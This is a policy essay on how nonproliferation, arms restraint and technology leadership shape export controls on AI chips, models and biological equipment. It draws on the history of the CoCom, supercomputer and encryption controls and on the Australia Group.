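# The competing aims of AI export controls: nonproliferation, arms restraint and technology leadership

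## What export controls are for, and how they reach AI

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical know-how abroad. Governments use them mainly to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from spreading, to prevent build-ups of tanks, missiles and other conventional arms that could threaten peace in a region, and to stay ahead of rivals in technology and trade. Many controlled items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A fermenter, for example, can grow cultures for a vaccine or for a weapon.

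Artificial intelligence is highly dual-use and is subject to its own export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment that makes them. Later American rules also covered exports to other countries, computing power rented over a network and, for a time, trained AI models. The three reasons for controlling exports lead to quite different rules for AI, and much of the argument about chip sales is about which reason should take priority.

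### Licences, lists and end uses

An export licence is a government document that authorises one particular transaction. About 95 percent of the items exported from the United States don't need one, according to the International Trade Administration's guide *U.S. Export Licenses*. Exporters are responsible for finding out whether they need a licence, and an item that needs none for one buyer may need one for another. They apply to the State Department for weapons, and usually to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for dual-use items. American law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

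BIS tells exporters to establish what they are sending, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. An exporter starts by looking the item up on the Commerce Control List, which describes controlled items in technical terms and gives each entry a code. A chart then shows which codes need a licence for which countries. This is called list-based control because the licence requirement follows from what the item is. The descriptions can be very specific. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025), on which member governments base their own lists, covers high-containment laboratories and the walk-through doors with inflatable seals that go into them.

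Lists are easy for exporters to apply because they can check a product's specification sheet against them, but a determined buyer can also read the lists and find ways around them. By 1991 it had become clear that a member of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had been running a secret weapons programme, largely by buying unlisted dual-use items and using them to build listed ones. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the governments that had written the list, responded with a second list for dual-use goods.

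A longer list would have the same problem, so governments also use end-use controls, which require a licence depending on who the buyer is or what the buyer will do with the item. Under American rules, an exporter who knows that an otherwise licence-free item will go into a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, or a missile to deliver one, must apply for a licence for certain destinations. An end-use control that covers unlisted items is called a catch-all control. Officials can also trigger the requirement by telling a company that its product may be going to a weapons programme. Catch-all controls cover much more than lists do, but they make every exporter partly responsible for investigating its customers, and they fail when a customer lies convincingly. The difference matters a lot for AI because a chip's performance can be measured, which makes the chip easy to list, but its specifications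 don't show what a customer will compute with it.

### The purposes in American law

Most American controls on dual-use items rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act's statement of policy, now section 4811 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, includes all three reasons for control among several others, in no order of priority.

The list of purposes starts with controlling items for use in "the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction or of conventional weapons". This is the nonproliferation aim, though Congress oddly put ordinary arms in the same phrase as nuclear ones. The next clause, on "the acquisition of destabilizing numbers or types of conventional weapons", is the arms-restraint aim. The words "numbers or types" matter because a thousand ordinary tanks or a handful of new weapons can destabilise a region. The same group of clauses also covers terrorism, disruption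 of critical infrastructure, and foreign military programmes that could threaten the United States or its allies.

The wording after that focuses more on American interests. One purpose is to "preserve the qualitative military superiority of the United States", which fits poorly with restraint between rivals, since only one side can be superior. Paragraph 3 ties national security to American leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. It adds that this leadership requires Americans to be competitive in global markets, and it obliges officials to keep checking that controls do not damage the leadership they are supposed to protect.

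The leadership aim therefore gives reasons both for and against restricting chip sales. Withholding the best chips from a rival protects the lead, but losing sales to other customers deprives American companies of the revenue that pays for the next generation. BIS (2026) expressed both concerns when it announced its November rule on remote use of AI chips, saying that the United States would promote worldwide adoption of its technology for legitimate commerce while making sure that nobody exploited sensitive technology against its security.

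The statute also addresses economic cost. Paragraph 1 permits controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy", and only to the extent necessary. Under paragraph 6, the government should limit unilateral controls to protecting specific interests, because one country's control on an item widely available elsewhere does little to stop anyone from getting it. ECRA did not settle how to balance security and export competitiveness, a problem that had troubled lawmakers for decades, according to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, a report for Congress (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021).

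Emerging technologies such as AI face a further three-part test, which Cremean (2025) sets out in *AI Export Controls*, a law journal note. Officials must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its "proliferation" abroad. Here, proliferation means the spread of a technology to foreign countries generally. The word now covers nerve-gas ingredients, rifles and software, so an official who defends an AI rule as a nonproliferation measure may not be referring to weapons.

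Paragraph 11 allows officials to use their powers "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the ten paragraphs before it. Taken literally, this would permit hardly any controls. Refusing a fermenter to a terrorist group, for example, does nothing for American manufacturing. The workable reading is that officials must take every objective into account. Judges seem unlikely to check whether they do, and Cremean expects courts to uphold agencies' export decisions. BIS can therefore rely on whichever purpose suits a given rule, and anyone who wants to know which aim the rule serves has to look at how BIS designed it.

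### Wassenaar and the weapons regimes

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements* (1996) states the arms-restraint aim most fully. It is the founding text of a group of states that coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. The members agreed to be open and responsible about transfers, "thus preventing destabilising accumulations". They also promised that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states", that it would not impede genuine civil trade, and that it would respect every state's right to acquire the means of self-defence. The promise of neutrality was a change from Wassenaar's predecessor, CoCom, which the Arms Control Association notes had existed to restrict exports to the Soviet bloc.

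ECRA's policy statement makes no such promise, and it is hard to see how it could, since superiority and leadership mean being ahead of someone else. Still, Wassenaar's neutrality has limits, because members also agreed to cooperate in denying arms and sensitive dual-use items for military use when the situation in a region, or the behaviour of a state, becomes a cause for serious concern.

The founding text does not define "destabilising". In 1998 members adopted a paper on how to analyse potentially destabilising accumulations, which appears in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018). The paper is non-binding and does not rank its criteria. The Arrangement also leaves licensing decisions to each government, and one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. A member that approves an essentially identical sale within three years of another's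 refusal need only notify the other members within 60 days.

The Wassenaar Arrangement makes all its decisions by consensus. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 participating states, including the United States, Russia and Ukraine but not China. According to *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a summary from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Russia vetoed several additions to the control lists, and a growing number of states responded by controlling those items on their own.

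Three other groups of supplier countries cover exports related to weapons of mass destruction. Like Wassenaar, they are informal and leave licensing decisions to each government.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India's 1974 nuclear test and now has 48 participating governments, including China and Russia. Its Trigger List covers items designed or prepared for nuclear use, and gets its name because a sale triggers a requirement for international inspections in the receiving country. Its Dual-Use List covers industrial goods that could contribute significantly to a bomb. Before adding an item to this list, the participants ask whether proliferators have sought it and whether controlling it is feasible. The participants could not agree on a public statement at their 2025 meeting, according to the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service.

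The Australia Group dates from 1985, the year after Iraq used chemical weapons, and has 43 members. Members require export licences for 89 chemicals that can be ingredients in chemical weapons, and for listed pathogens and equipment. According to the group's *Activities* page, members refuse an export only when they have a well-founded concern about diversion to weapons. A member must also consult before licensing a sale that another has refused, which stops exporters from shopping around for a lenient government.

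The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers rockets, cruise missiles and drones that could deliver such weapons. Its membership grew from 7 to 35 and then stalled, according to SIPRI (2022). Its main threshold is a payload of 500 kilograms carried 300 kilometres, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. For systems above that threshold, the MTCR guidelines prescribe a "strong presumption to deny" whatever the stated purpose, which makes them much stricter than the Australia Group's. Members could not agree on a chair in 2025 and held no plenary meeting.

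### Five questions that separate the aims

Governments often invoke the three aims together, and sometimes one rule serves them all. A rule that keeps bomb-making equipment from a hostile state clearly does. But differences between the aims appear when someone has to write a rule.

| | Nonproliferation | Arms restraint | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who goes without? | Anyone who might make or use the weapon, including terrorists | Buyers whose build-up would upset a region | A particular rival |
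| How many suppliers must join? | Ideally all | The main arms sellers, including those who arm opposing sides | The few who make the best version |
| Where does the threshold sit? | At what the weapon requires | Where more arms would tip a balance | A little behind one's own best |
| How long must the control last? | As long as the weapon is dangerous | Until the region calms down | Until the rival can make its own |
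| What counts as success? | No new holder of the weapon | No destabilising build-up | A lasting lead in capability and sales |

The number of suppliers is probably the most awkward of these for AI. A weapons programme needs only one careless seller, so Australia Group members want every exporting country, and every country on the shipping route, to adopt similar measures. For the same reason, having China and Russia in the Nuclear Suppliers Group is worth some frustration. A control meant to keep China behind cannot have China as a partner, but it can still work if very few countries make the item.

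Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019), in *Export Controls in the Age of AI*, found few components of AI over which the United States had a clear monopoly or could count on allies to match its controls. The notable exception was the equipment and expertise for designing and producing chips, where a small number of democracies still had an edge. Even a group that small takes continued effort to coordinate, and Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, were still urging Washington to rally its partners.

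A nonproliferation threshold can stay fixed as technology improves. The MTCR's limits of a 500-kilogram payload and a 300-kilometre range describe a dangerous missile however good the world's best rockets become. A threshold meant to preserve a technological lead has meaning only relative to the frontier. As chips improve, a government can raise the limit so that the rival always gets something slightly out of date, or hold it fixed and let the gap widen every year. Both policies are coherent, but the second denies the rival far more. Technical thresholds suit arms restraint least of the three aims, because control lists limit the performance of single items, while arms restraint is concerned with the total a country accumulates. Sellers could stay under every limit on a list and still contribute to an arms race.

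The value of delay also differs between technology leadership and nonproliferation. Leung and colleagues describe the Cold War controls as an effort to deny or delay Soviet access to militarily useful technology, and a country trying to stay ahead can hope for little more than delay. In nonproliferation, delay gives diplomacy more time, but the effort has still failed if the state gets the bomb five years later.

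Lost sales count as a failure of the control itself only when its aim is technology leadership. As an example, Leung and colleagues link a 1999 law that moved communications satellites onto the American munitions list to a fall in the American share of the satellite components market, from 90 percent in 1995 to 56 percent in 1999. The dates give this link little support, since the fall had already happened by the year of the law. Leung and colleagues also make a stronger, more general argument that, because technology companies pay for research out of worldwide revenue, a control that reduces sales enough can shrink the lead it was meant to protect.

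### One shipment, judged three ways

Suppose a university in Malaysia, a country on good terms with the United States, orders several hundred advanced AI chips for a computing centre that all its departments will share.

An official who cared only about nonproliferation would ask whether virologists or chemists use the centre and whether anyone checks what they run. Malaysia's good relations with Washington would help its case if its record on weapons were equally good. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) let governments speed up licences for destinations with excellent nonproliferation credentials. The modest size of the order would be less reassuring, because a few chips may be enough to run a model that gives dangerous help. Without a well-founded concern, the official would approve the sale, perhaps on condition that the university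 screens its users.

If the aim were arms restraint, the official would ask whether the university works for the armed forces and whether Malaysia or a neighbour is in the middle of a military build-up. Several hundred chips in a civilian computing centre would hardly matter. The official would approve the order, and would have to treat a similar one from a university across the border the same way.

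The aim of technology leadership can support either approving or restricting the sale. Approval would earn money for an American company and keep a group of researchers working on American hardware. But somebody could ship the chips on to China, or a Chinese company could rent them remotely, which are reasons to refuse the sale or attach conditions. The American rule of November 2026 addresses both risks. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced computing items to Malaysia and four other countries where BIS sees a risk of diversion. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but a Malaysian university would not be. Data centres also face a new control if they provide "significant" computing power to companies based in countries under an American arms embargo,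 including China.

If the centre instead rented its idle hours to a Chinese carmaker training driver-assistance software, the leadership official would have a strong reason to object and the nonproliferation official would have none. If it had no Chinese customers but a local team was using the chips to study how viruses become more transmissible, the nonproliferation official would be the one who should worry. A licence condition that bans Chinese tenants would not affect the virus research, while the carmaker would pass a rule that screens biological research.

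### Where a government can intervene

A government can control AI at several points besides the chips in that shipment. Earlier in the supply chain, it can control the tools that make chips. Later, it can control remote access to chips in somebody else's data centre, and the use of a running model that stays on its owner's machines. It can also control model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run a copy. Other possible targets are specialised tools, from software for designing proteins to the fermenters on the Australia Group's list.

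Cremean observes that governments have mostly chosen to control hardware. They do so because customs officers can stop a crate more easily than software, which fits on a thumb drive. In September 2026 the European Union added chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing circuits to its dual-use list, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). Mariani's *Export Controls Beyond Security* recounts that the American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went further, covering model weights as well as chips, before the Trump administration cancelled it.

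The point at which a government applies controls also favours some aims over others. Chipmaking tools come from few countries and affect everything a rival's industry can build, so controlling them suits a government trying to keep a lead. Such controls are a poorly targeted way to stop one laboratory from making a pathogen. Controls on specialised biological equipment address that danger much more directly, but do almost nothing to hold back a rival's AI industry.

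## Supercomputers and encryption, 1949 to 2000

Western governments tried to keep powerful computers away from the Soviet Union, and later from countries that might use them to design nuclear weapons. In the 1990s American officials required a licence to export computers above a certain speed, much as they now do with AI chips. They also controlled the export of encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them.

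### The CoCom veto

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris, began work in January 1950. Its members came to include the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. They kept lists of munitions, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods, and they agreed not to sell embargoed items to communist countries unless every member consented. But CoCom rested on a gentlemen's agreement rather than a treaty, and it had no means of punishing a member that ignored a decision.

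The United States used the veto far more than any other member. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that members considered 1,087 requests for exceptions to the embargo in 1977 and rejected 31. The United States had objected to 30 of those. It also made the most requests, probably because American firms were the preferred or only supplier of many computers. Washington had further control over its allies' exports through its own licences. A French company that wanted to resell controlled American goods, for example, needed an American licence too.

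French officials suspected that the Americans used licensing delays to win business for themselves. But American controls sometimes sent business to French firms. In July 1978 President Carter refused the American company Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the policy the following April, but the contract went to a French firm.

CoCom served the leadership aim by denying technology to a named rival, and that aim made it hard to decide where the control list should end. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes a 1976 report for the Defense Department that argued for controlling computers even in ordinary commercial use, on the grounds that widespread use would prepare Soviet society to exploit advanced technology. The same reasoning could justify controlling almost anything useful to the Soviet economy.

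After the Soviet bloc collapsed, CoCom's members could no longer agree on which countries to restrict. They decided in November 1993 to close it, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. The looser Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996, with Russia among its 33 founding members. It gives no member a veto over another's sales.

### Whether CoCom slowed the Soviet Union

There is a reasonable case that CoCom's embargo worked. Lind and Mastanduno cite Philip Hanson, who found in a 1981 study of Soviet technology imports that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, conclude that CoCom broadly worked, despite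 constant complaints at the time that it didn't.

Those complaints had some basis. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology. Using papers from a Soviet defector, the Defense Department calculated that such acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. In the worst scandal, Toshiba Machine of Japan and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied computer-controlled milling equipment that a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had earlier turned the Soviet buyers down but, according to Lind and Mastanduno, changed its mind after learning that French firms were already selling them similar machines.

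The theft is also evidence that the embargo had some effect, because a government does not assign a thousand agents to obtain things it can easily buy or make. But nobody can separate the embargo's effect from that of the Soviet Union's own inefficiency. Galeev and Sastry found that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee would all pursue the same IBM computer, often outbidding one another. Lind and Mastanduno think that the failure to absorb and spread technology was perhaps the main reason for the gap. I would not put much weight on the exact number of years in the estimates of the gap, because they came from officials in the department that most wanted strict controls.

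Whatever delay CoCom achieved helped the West keep its military lead, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from becoming a dangerous military power.

### Computer thresholds and country tiers

The United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, agreed in 1984 to coordinate sales to countries outside the communist bloc as well. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, call this the first explicit multilateral attempt to control supercomputers for nonproliferation. Nonproliferation was therefore already a second reason to control supercomputers when the Cold War ended.

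The main worry about exporting supercomputers was nuclear weapons. A fast computer can simulate a nuclear explosion, so designers need fewer real tests and can conceal their progress more easily. But a simulation depends on data from past tests, which few countries have. The designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules, and an ordinary personal computer is enough for a simple design. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), summarises an Energy Department study which found that faster computers would help China's nuclear programme most, especially under a ban on testing. India and Pakistan could also make better use of such machines after their tests of May 1998.

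All three countries had already exploded nuclear devices, so the controls could do little to stop a country from getting its first bomb, which is what nonproliferation usually means. They were better suited to slowing the improvement of existing arsenals, and so to preserving an American military advantage.

Officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From January 1996 the licence threshold depended on the destination. Exports to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Exports to tier 2, which included South America and much of Southeast Asia, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 covered about 50 countries that posed some risk of proliferation or diversion, and its threshold was lower for military buyers than for civilian ones. Sales to tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, were essentially prohibited. Tier 3 included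 Israel as well as China and Russia, a grouping that makes more sense as nonproliferation than as an attempt to hold back rivals.

The thresholds then rose quickly:

| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Sales covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | General threshold |
| 1994 | 1,500 | General threshold |
| January 1996 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | Tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | Tier 3 |
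| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3 |

Each date is when the government announced or issued the change, and some changes took effect months later. The tier 2 threshold reached 45,000 in August 2000, and President Clinton merged the first two tiers in January 2001.

After the 1996 change, approved licences for high-performance computers fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to testimony in the U.S. Senate's *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). Exporters now had to judge for themselves whether a customer was civilian, and China bought 77 such computers without individual licences in less than two years. One Sun Microsystems computer ended up at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha and was returned to the United States in 1997. Russia's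 nuclear weapons laboratory at Arzamas-16 obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules. After two years of negotiation, Russia moved them to a commercial computing centre in the same town.

Congress responded with a law that required exporters to give notice of any tier 3 sale above 2,000 MTOPS and gave officials ten days to object. In *Supercomputer Export Controls*, Milhollin (1999), who ran a research project on the spread of nuclear weapons, told a House committee that he had recommended reinstating the controls. The law also required officials to check on computers after delivery. These visits usually confirmed only where a machine was, which was little evidence of what it was computing. By January 2002, there was a backlog of about 700 checks.

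Officials mostly raised the thresholds in the table to keep them just above the speed of computers that would soon be widely sold, rather than basing them on what weapon designers needed or on the distance to the best American machines. In August 2000 they expected computers with eight ordinary processors, rated at 26,000 MTOPS, to be widely available within months, and they set the limit at 28,000. Their justification to Congress discussed 22 military uses of computers below the new limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) counted 172 such uses in a study that the government had commissioned.

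GAO was right that this was a weak security assessment, but a threshold based on danger would have been unworkable. Unlike the limits on missiles, a fixed limit on computing speed eventually covers ordinary office computers. Engineers had designed the F-22, America's most advanced fighter, on a computer rated at 958 MTOPS, and by 2004 most new desktop computers were rated at between 6,000 and 12,000.

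### Why clusters defeated the threshold

A licensing threshold for each machine works only if a buyer who needs a lot of computing power must buy a powerful machine. By the late 1990s, an engineer could instead network many ordinary computers, run parts of a calculation on them at the same time and combine the results. Twenty personal computers rated at 3,500 MTOPS each have a combined theoretical rating of 70,000 MTOPS, but none of them would have needed a licence for export to China in late 2000.

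In December 2000, when the threshold was 28,000 MTOPS, GAO reported that people had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS with readily available parts, and it called the control system ineffective. Raising the threshold to 70,000 would not have helped, since a buyer could add more machines, and a threshold low enough to cover the components would also have covered ordinary personal computers.

Clusters had drawbacks. Some calculations need constant communication between their parts, and for these a slow network wastes much of the extra power. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because without a manufacturer's software staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. This work might have deterred a small weapons programme, but India had people with the skills to do it. One Indian computing centre was advertising its own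 cluster design while it was on the American list of buyers linked to weapons programmes.

One proposal was to control the switches and interface cards that connect the machines. Critics replied that this equipment was cheap and available from other countries, and American companies thought only some of the most advanced networking equipment could be controlled. GAO, the Defense Science Board and a think-tank commission all recommended dropping MTOPS. Clinton said in January 2001 that he supported ending the computer controls altogether, but a law Congress had passed kept them in place.

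### Encryption

Encryption was even harder to contain because there was no machine to stop at the border. For decades the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporters had to apply to the State Department as if they were selling weapons. The main purpose was to ensure that American intelligence agencies could still read foreign messages. This aim was closer to preserving a national advantage than to nonproliferation or arms restraint, although officials also worried about terrorists using encryption.

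In the early 1990s, companies could easily export only weak encryption products, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a group of computers to try them all. Each additional bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key is far beyond any such search. Foreign customers therefore had reason to prefer suppliers who could sell them longer keys.

The government lost control of published code first. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book. The export rules did not cover printed books, so a reader abroad could scan the pages and turn them back into working software.

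Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use controls in 1996. Rules issued in January 2000 let companies sell retail encryption products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. The rules also let programmers post source code publicly if they notified the government.

In *H200*, an essay against strict controls on AI chips, Lewis argues that foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the encryption restrictions ended, after which American companies came to dominate internet software and services. He gives no figures, and American internet companies had many other advantages. But the restrictions could plausibly have helped foreign competitors, because the mathematics was public and a competent programmer in any country could write a substitute without a factory.

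### Reinsch's dilemma

William Reinsch ran the Commerce Department's export controls in the late 1990s and defended the higher computer thresholds before Congress. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a 2026 column for the Washington think tank CSIS, he writes that hostile countries get military capabilities if a government controls too little. He adds that if it controls too much, its own companies lose the revenue that pays for their next products, and foreign buyers turn to other suppliers or develop alternatives. His examples include high-performance computers and encryption.

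The computer case gives surprisingly little support to his warning about controlling too much. American law had a test for this called foreign availability, which was met if buyers could get comparable goods from abroad, without restriction and in large enough quantities to make the control pointless. When GAO applied the test in 1998, computers above 2,000 MTOPS did not meet it. American manufacturers dominated the world market and reported losing no sales in tier 3 countries to foreign competitors. Japan and Germany had similar controls. China and India were building high-performance computers, but in small numbers, with lower quality and with American technology.

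The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was a Cold War concept and too narrow a test. The objection was reasonable, because a computer that shops sell by the million can be impossible to control even if every supplier is American. That bears on whether a control can work, but it does not show that American companies were losing business to foreign rivals.

The sums at stake in China were also small. In 2004 China bought $780 million of American computers and components, about 3 percent of American exports of such goods. The Cold War system as a whole may have cost much more. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* cites a 1987 National Academy of Sciences estimate that it cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year. By 1998 the government had already raised the computer threshold several times, so GAO's findings can't show what would have happened if it had stayed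 at 195.

The harm from controlling too little is harder to judge. Computers reached weapons institutions at Arzamas-16 and Changsha, but neither case shows that a weapon improved as a result. The government was loosening the controls without knowing what they had prevented. Researchers working on its main study of the subject had asked security agencies which countries could use fast computers for which military purposes, and had "received few answers".

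Reinsch concludes that neither strict nor loose controls work. He compares technological competition to a marathon, which a runner can win by tripping a rival or by running faster, and he prefers running faster. This is sensible advice for a country trying to keep a lead. In the 1990s, for example, American computer companies stayed ahead while the thresholds rose almost a thousandfold. The advice helps much less with nonproliferation, because a government that wants a nuclear weapon doesn't need to overtake the United States, and better American computers don't make its weapon less dangerous.

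## Biological weapons: laboratory equipment and AI tools for biology

The computer controls of the 1990s mostly concerned states that already had weapons programmes. With biological weapons, governments also worry about terrorist groups and even individuals, because pathogens multiply and producing them doesn't require industry on the scale of a nuclear programme. Nonproliferation is therefore the main reason for controlling biological equipment, and for most of the past 40 years it has been almost the only one.

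### Vetting every buyer

The Australia Group started with chemical weapons and added biological ones in 1991. Its five lists now cover chemical ingredients, chemical production facilities and equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. According to *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025), technical experts from member governments discuss new technologies in one committee, licensing officials consider proposals to change the lists in another, and every decision needs consensus. The Group usually meets only twice a year, and each government must then change its own rules. In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) was still adding to American law decisions that the Group had made in Rome in early 2023.

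Under the Australia Group's guidelines, a government should refuse to export a listed item to any destination if it judges that the buyer wants it for a weapons programme or terrorism, or that there is a significant risk of diversion. Officials consider the record of everyone involved in the sale, including middlemen, and whether the buyer can store the item securely, so a legitimate laboratory in an allied country could be refused solely because its storage is insecure. The Group adopted these formal guidelines in June 2002, along with tougher controls aimed partly at terrorists, according to a press release kept by the Acronym Institute.

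The test depends so little on nationality because of the threat from small groups. Officials who fear a state's weapons programme can refuse sales to that state, but a terrorist cell might be in a friendly country and order through a respectable-looking company. A supplier therefore has to turn away everyone it can't vet. By the same reasoning, a hospital in a rival country should get its equipment if it passes the checks, though perhaps more slowly than one in a trusted country.

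The Group's rule against undercutting requires members to consult a member that has already refused a similar sale. But if Germany blocks the sale of a fermenter to a company, France may still license a similar machine for that company after consulting Germany. The rule also doesn't cover refusals under catch-all controls, so if Germany blocks an unlisted item, France need not consult anyone. It doesn't bind China or Russia, which are not members.

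Buyers got around the computer thresholds by linking many small machines together, and the Group has also anticipated this problem. Its equipment list covers only fermenters above a minimum size, but the Group suggests that governments alert manufacturers to bulk orders of smaller ones.

### The American rule of January 2025

On 16 January 2025, four days before President Biden left office, BIS put new controls on two kinds of laboratory instrument in *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025). The first is the high-parameter flow cytometer, which measures many characteristics of individual cells at once. The rule covers cytometers and cell sorters that have at least 26 detectors or channels, or that are specially designed for spectral analysis. The second is the liquid chromatography mass spectrometer specially designed for "top-down" proteomics, the study of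 whole proteins rather than fragments. The rule also covers the know-how for developing or producing either instrument, but exempts medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration has cleared for sale.

BIS was concerned about the data the two instruments produce, although neither instrument grows or modifies pathogens. The data are detailed and plentiful enough to train AI systems and biological design tools. BIS warned that "countries of concern" could use them to develop military applications of AI, such as human performance enhancement, brain–machine interfaces, synthetic materials inspired by biology, "and possibly biological weapons".

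The licensing policy depended heavily on the destination:

| Destination | Treatment of the instruments |
|---|---|
| A group made up mainly of close partners (Country Group A:1) | No licence needed |
| Most other countries on reasonable terms with Washington | Licence required in principle, but a standing exception usually made an individual one unnecessary |
| Arms-embargoed countries that are not also on the national-security list, such as Somalia | Licence required, with case-by-case review |
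| China, Russia and others on both lists, Macau, and countries under terrorism-related controls or broad embargoes | Licence required, with a presumption of denial |

BIS expected the rule to add about 1,170 licences a year.

This design serves the leadership aim far more than nonproliferation. The rule let most of the world buy the instruments without an individual licence, whereas one meant to keep them from terrorists would vet laboratories everywhere. It also treated a university in Shanghai more strictly than an unknown buyer in Mogadishu. BIS gave national security, regional stability and anti-terrorism as its reasons for control, rather than using its separate category for chemical and biological weapons. In case-by-case reviews, officials were to consider whether a sale would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. BIS also did not cite any decision by the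 Australia Group, although it had done so for earlier biological controls.

The technology leadership that BIS wanted to protect was mainly military. BIS mentioned an executive order on the American "bioeconomy" but did not claim that the rule would protect American companies' market share. The exemption for medical devices would also make little sense if the agency had wanted to hold back medicine in China generally. Still, the controls could slow Chinese drug research, because drug developers use the same instruments.

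The rule could serve nonproliferation, because a state weapons programme with better data could build better design tools, and those tools might later leak to others. But the same argument applies to dangerous data from any laboratory, including an American one that publishes its results. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes governing new pathogen data directly, under rules that leave little to each scientist's judgement. This would address the weapons danger more precisely than restricting instruments that mostly measure harmless cells.

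### Why AI models fit the lists badly

Biological AI tools are models trained on large amounts of biological data, often genetic or protein sequences. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, gives the example of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure and interactions of biological molecules. Researchers use such tools to develop vaccines and cancer treatments, but some of the same abilities could help someone design a harmful agent.

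The Australia Group's equipment list of October 2025 has a single software entry, which covers programs designed for certain machines that make DNA or RNA, if the programs can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequences. BIS adopted this control in a rule titled *Commerce Control List* (2021). The entry doesn't cover a model that designs proteins but isn't made for such a machine. It also excludes any program in the public domain, which the Group defines as available without restrictions on its further spread. Many open-weight models would probably meet this definition, so a company could take its model outside the control by publishing it.

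Removing that exemption would still leave the problem of how to describe a dangerous model. Anyone can check a fermenter's volume, but there is no equally simple measure of a model's ability to help with a weapon, and a small specialised model may be more useful for one task than a much larger general one. Brockmann notes that governments struggle to write list entries while a technology's defining characteristics are still changing.

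Remote access also makes export controls harder to apply. The Group defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the country, but a foreign user can send questions to a model that never leaves its owner's data centre. Some of the answers might count as controlled technology, because the lists cover technical assistance directly associated with listed pathogens, but licensing officials could not review them one by one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) treats the Australia Group as a partial model for governing AI in biology, but concludes that verification is the central unsolved problem, since digital and biological materials are much harder to account for than the uranium or plutonium in a bomb.

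The Australia Group's public response to AI has been limited. Members discussed AI at their plenary meeting in Sydney in July 2025 and "noted both its benefits and risks", according to the chair's statement (Australia Group, 2025). The statement from the Paris meeting the following June used the same phrase (Australia Group, 2026). Members updated the control lists at both meetings, but neither statement mentions a control on AI models. Their deliberations are confidential, so they may have gone further in private. *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response*, an article in The Strategist, urged Australia to make AI a priority for the Group.

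Brockmann reports that many members prefer to warn companies and use catch-all controls until they understand a new technology well enough to list it. That is sensible for AI, since a premature definition could cover thousands of harmless research programs. But the rule against undercutting doesn't apply to catch-all refusals. If one member stopped a company from sending a biological model to a suspicious buyer, another could approve a similar sale without asking why. Extending the duty to consult to catch-all refusals would help, and members could do it without first agreeing on how to define a dangerous model.

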